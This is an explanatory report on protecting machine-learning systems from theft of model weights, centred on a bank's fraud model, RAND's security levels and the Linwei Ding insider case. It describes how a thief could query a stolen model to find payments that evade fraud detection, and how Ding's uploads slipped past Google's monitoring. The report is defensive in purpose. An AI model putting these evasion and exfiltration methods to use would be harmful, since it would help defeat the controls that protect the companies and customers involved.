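Suppose ten data scientists together request 15 new packages a month, and each package takes 40 minutes to review. The reviews would take 120 hours a year. If a malicious package exposed 25 credentials per person, replacing them at 15 minutes each would take about 63 hours. The reviews would therefore have to prevent about two such incidents a year to save as much staff time as they use, and few teams should expect that many. The stronger reason for reviews is to help prevent the loss of customer data, which could cost far more than staff time.

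The bank can also reduce the burden of the controls by matching them to the work. Lock files, waiting periods and limits on outgoing connections need little attention once set up, so they can apply everywhere. Data scientists could try out reviewed and unreviewed packages freely in a separate environment that contains only invented data and no passwords. Full review would begin when they wanted to use the code with real payments or add it to the pipeline that trains the live model.

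## Theft of model files by intruders and insiders

Malware on a training server can copy the finished model along with any payment records stored there, and an employee with the right permissions can also copy the model. Either way, the thief gets a file that runs on any suitable computer.

### What a thief can do with the weights

A thief who has the weights can query the model without going through the owner's interface. According to the OWASP AI Exchange, attacks on a stolen copy bypass rate limiting, access control and detection. Filtering outputs and hiding confidence scores also stop working, because the service around the model applies these controls and the stolen file doesn't include them.

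Once a thief has the model file, the rate r in the delay formula for searches, T = N / (k r), depends only on the thief's hardware. A search of 10,000 queries takes about a week at one query per minute, but 100 seconds on a machine that scores 100 payments per second. The search does not appear in the bank's logs until the finished payment arrives. The thief can also test a long list of people for membership in the training data, using exact scores that the bank never shows its customers.

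Once a language model has been stolen, the thief can run it for little additional money. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND study, names only two things the thief still needs. One is the model's architecture, the arrangement of its layers, which the thief may be able to infer from the weights. The other is computing power, which RAND put at less than $0.005 per 1,000 tokens, or under $5,000 for a billion. By comparison, RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

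The bank can't revoke a copied model file as it could a stolen access key. RAND counts at least one, and arguably two, leading models that leaked irreversibly, and cites news reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024. The bank could retrain its fraud model on newer data and different inputs, which would make the stolen copy less useful for predicting the new model's output. Some payments developed to get past the old model would probably still get past the new one, as in any transfer attack. The daily spending limit on each card would still work, because the payment system enforces it regardless of the model's output.

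### The Linwei Ding case

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, took confidential files about the infrastructure on which Google trains and runs its AI models. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*, the files described Google's own AI chips, its systems built on graphics chips, a custom network card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. The files were not model weights, but the case is relevant to protecting weights because companies use the same kinds of permissions and logs to protect both.

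The U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024) listed more than 500 confidential files, and the department's *Superseding Indictment Charges Chinese National in Relation to Alleged Plan* raised the number to more than 1,000. Ding's job required access to such material, so he didn't have to break in. He copied text and screenshots into the notes program on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDF files, and uploaded those to a personal Google account between 21 May 2022 and 2 May 2023.

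According to The Wire China, a news magazine that followed the trial, Google's software missed Ding's uploads because it looked for signs such as the name of a document's author or the internal folder it came from, and copying the text into a note removed both. A manual search was hopeless because Google's upload and download software logs six million events a day, or about two billion over the period of the uploads. Ding's files were roughly one in two million of those events.

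Google noticed a later batch of 66 files in early December 2023, partly because some contained information about employees. When an investigator contacted him, Ding denied having another job and signed a statement that he had deleted all confidential material. The investigator closed the case without finding the earlier uploads. According to the Justice Department's dates, Ding downloaded the stolen files to his own computer after signing that statement.

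At the end of December, somebody told Google that Ding had presented his own AI company to investors in Beijing. Staff went back through the records only after that.

| Record | What it showed | When Google acted on it |
|---|---|---|
| Upload log, 2022–23 | Hundreds of PDF files sent to a personal account | After the tip, up to 19 months later |
| Upload log, December 2023 | 66 more files | Within about a week, but the inquiry went no further |
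| Badge and network records | A badge in use in California while the laptop was in China | After the tip |
| Laptop log | Deletion of thousands of PDF files | It locked the laptop half an hour later |

The indictment describes a Google system that compares the location of an employee's badge with that of their computer and raises an alert if they differ. Ding had asked an intern to swipe his badge while he was away, and the system failed to flag the mismatch. Google suspended his network access within an hour of the tip but didn't lock his laptop until the next morning, which gave him time to delete the local copies.

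Google still had the old logs. If it had kept them for only twelve months, it would have lost the record of every upload before late December 2022.

A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts because the evidence did not show that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters, 2026, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*). The theft convictions stood. On 1 September he received one year minus a day in prison, two years of supervised release and an order to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). He is appealing, and in October the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions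 five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*).

The harm he did is less clear. Prosecutors offered no evidence that he passed the files to anyone, and a defence expert thought it very implausible that someone could rebuild Google's system from them.

A cruder rule that only counted files might have caught him earlier. He uploaded 129 files on the first day, so an alert for anyone who sends more than, say, 50 files a day to a personal account would have flagged him. It would also have flagged employees innocently uploading family photographs, but Google could have reduced the number of cases to check by limiting the alert to engineers with access to chip designs.

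### Roles and separate areas

Least privilege could not have stopped Ding from reading what his work required. It can better protect model weights because, as RAND points out, most uses of a model do not need free read access to its full weights. A company can instead give staff what RAND calls a copy-resistant interface, which lets them run the model without being able to copy its weights.

The separate training area that helps the bank check for poisoned data can also protect the model weights if the bank gives access only to people who need to work there directly, as the OWASP AI Exchange recommends.

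| Person or program | Access to payment data | Access to the fraud model's weights |
|---|---|---|
| Data engineers | Read and change raw records | None |
| Data scientists | Read prepared records inside the training area | Send test payments and see scores |
| Training pipeline | Read approved records | Write new weights |
| Release service | None | Copy approved weights to the live server |
| System administrators | Encrypted files only | Encrypted files only |
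| Security staff | Logs only | Logs only |

An intruder who steals a data scientist's password can query the model inside the bank but can't download it. The intruder can still search for payments that mislead the model, so the internal test service needs its own logs and limits.

The weak point is work that needs the weights themselves, such as finding out why a model gives strange answers. The bank can let a data scientist submit a program that runs inside the training area and returns only a short report. Someone has to check that the program doesn't put the weights in the report.

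### Approval by two people

In the rare cases when a person needs the file, the bank can require a second person to approve the request. The request should name the file, the purpose, the destination and an end time, and the approver should come from another team. The storage software then issues a temporary credential for that file alone.

Under a two-person approval rule, a dishonest employee needs an accomplice, a careless approver or a second person's credentials. The attacker in LiteLLM's October breach had such credentials, so approvals should come from a separate physical device. No single administrator should be able to switch the rule off.

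Two-person approval is practical for a few valuable files. Google could hardly have required it for every internal page an engineer opens, so it would not have helped against Ding.

### Hardware-protected computing

Encryption protects weights on a disk, but a model has to decrypt them to run, and an administrator could read them from memory at that moment. Hardware-protected computing, also called confidential computing, closes this gap with the trusted execution environments that OWASP recommends for live models. It usually works as follows:

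1. The bank stores the weights only in encrypted form.
2. When a server starts the model, the processor sets aside protected memory, calculates a hash of the software loaded there, and signs the hash with a key built into the chip.
3. A separate key service checks the signature and compares the hash with a list of approved software.
4. If they match, the service sends the decryption key into the protected memory, and the software decrypts the weights there.

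An administrator who copies the disk gets unreadable data, and altered software never receives the decryption key. The OWASP AI Exchange suggests using the same technique in the development environment to hide weights and training data even from the engineers who build the model.

The protection then depends on the approved software. If that software includes a command to save the model to a file, anyone who can run the command can export the weights, so two people should approve each change to the approved list. The chips can also have flaws, and large models need graphics processors that support the technique, which is why OWASP recommends it only where it is available and possible.

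### Logs of reads and transfers

Restricting access also makes the logs easier to use. Suppose only the release service and a backup program routinely read the fraud model's weights, and people read them five times a month with approval. Security staff can review all five reads by people, which they could never do with six million events a day.

The storage system should log each read, recording the person or program, the file, the amount of data and the approval. A second log should record what data leaves the area, how much and where it goes. Staff need both logs because a thief can rename, encrypt or split a file after reading it, just as Ding's notes lost the marks that Google's software looked for. If an account reads 200 megabytes of weights at 14:02 and sends 200 megabytes of unrecognisable data to a new address at 14:10, staff can detect the theft by comparing the two logs.

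### RAND's attack routes and security levels

RAND's study covers more than insider theft and identifies 38 ways to steal weights. According to Hogan Lovells' *Picking AI's Brain*, these fall into nine categories. One is running unauthorised code, which includes exploiting software flaws, even those for which a patch exists. Another is compromising credentials, such as by stealing passwords. Others include supply-chain attacks such as malicious packages, physical access to the machines, and the recruitment or coercion of staff. The study is based on interviews with 32 experts and evidence of real attacks, and its estimates of who could carry out which attack are rough averages of expert opinion.

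It also defines five security levels according to the attacker that a system should be able to withstand.

| Level | Attacker |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional criminals looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Organised cybercrime groups and insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state cyber agencies |
| 5 | The same agencies when the theft is a top priority |

Few laboratories disclose which security level they have reached. In *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker estimates that most leading laboratories are completing level 2 and moving into level 3, with a few starting on parts of level 4. If this one person's guess is right, many laboratories still need better protection against theft by their own employees.

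When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it described more than 100 security controls, including two-person authorisation for access to weights, a list of programs permitted on staff computers, and limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Its policy at the time covered basic insider threats but excluded sophisticated insiders and those working for a state, so the controls may not have been meant to stop a patient employee with wide access.

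### Limits on outgoing data

A limit on outgoing data is throttling applied to files. It exploits the size of large models, which RAND expects to make theft easier to monitor or prevent. If S is the size of the file, L the daily limit on each route out and k the number of routes the thief controls, the theft takes

T = S / (k L)

days. As with user accounts, extra routes shorten the delay, so the limit should cover the whole area that holds the weights and not each machine separately.

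The table shows how long a theft would take if the thief could use all the permitted traffic and the limit applied evenly throughout the day.

| File | Size | At 10 gigabytes a day | At 100 gigabytes a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large language model | 1 terabyte | 100 days | 10 days |
| The same model, compressed to a quarter | 250 gigabytes | 25 days | 2.5 days |
| Small language model with 8 billion weights | 16 gigabytes | 1.6 days | 4 hours |
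| The bank's fraud model | 200 megabytes | 29 minutes | 3 minutes |

The compressed version is what a thief would get by rounding each weight from 16 bits to 4, which usually makes a model slightly worse but still useful. Companies also make small versions of their large models, which keep much of the value in a far smaller file. The limit does nothing to protect the fraud model or documents like Ding's. If his 1,000 files averaged five megabytes, they would have fitted into half a day's allowance at the lower limit.

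Even 100 days helps only if somebody investigates in that time. Ding's main series of uploads lasted 346 days. Someone who took 10 gigabytes a day for that long would have almost 3.5 terabytes. But a large model with half its layers missing doesn't work, so catching the thief on day 50 would still prevent most of the damage.

Legitimate traffic makes a low limit hard to keep. A company that runs its model in 20 data centres has to send the full terabyte to each of them whenever it releases a new version. If staff lift the limit for a day to do this, a thief can send the model out that day too. A safer exception would allow one encrypted file to go to one listed destination after two people approve it.

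Any limit on outbound network traffic must still allow the model's replies through. A service that sends a billion four-kilobyte replies a day sends four terabytes, enough for four copies of the model. An intruder who controlled the server and hid stolen data in 1 per cent of that traffic could remove 40 gigabytes a day and steal the whole model in 25 days. The company can send replies through a separate gateway that accepts only text of limited length, but well-hidden data might still get through. Limiting network traffic also doesn't stop someone from carrying the model out on a disk.

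### The cost to research

Suppose a laboratory has 40 researchers who each ask for direct access to model weights three times a week. If each request takes 35 minutes of waiting and checking, the laboratory loses 70 hours a week, nearly two full-time jobs. If an interface that makes the weights hard to copy can handle nine requests in ten, the loss falls to seven hours, though somebody has to build and maintain the interface. Restricting copies of weights therefore takes fairly little staff time, as long as researchers can still run their experiments.

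The techniques and design knowledge behind AI models are harder to protect than weights. A company can keep weights on a few servers, but this knowledge is spread across code, documents, chats and people's memories, and it can leak in a conversation. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a follow-up to RAND's study of weights, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) mainly recommend compartmentalisation, which means dividing information so that few people know all of it. They expect the two lowest security levels to impose little burden and the third to be achievable in a normal company. The top two could involve isolated buildings, government-style vetting and limits on researchers' travel and communication.

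Such restrictions can slow the research they protect. The follow-up study reports that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given language-model performance about every eight months. If secrecy slowed a laboratory's progress by a tenth from that pace, then after a year it would need about 11 per cent more computing power to get the same result:

2^(0.1 × 12/8) ≈ 1.11.

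For a company that spends billions on computing, disruption to daily work could cost more than the security measures themselves. A leak could cost even more if it gave a competitor several years of work. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues accept that a company may reasonably choose level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its know-how. The company would then have fairly weak protection against someone like Ding, but the strictest rules would apply where they interfere least with daily work.

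The choice is easier for the bank, because its data scientists can test the fraud model through an internal service and almost none of them will miss being able to download it. But they will still know which details of a payment raise its score, and one of them could tell a fraudster.
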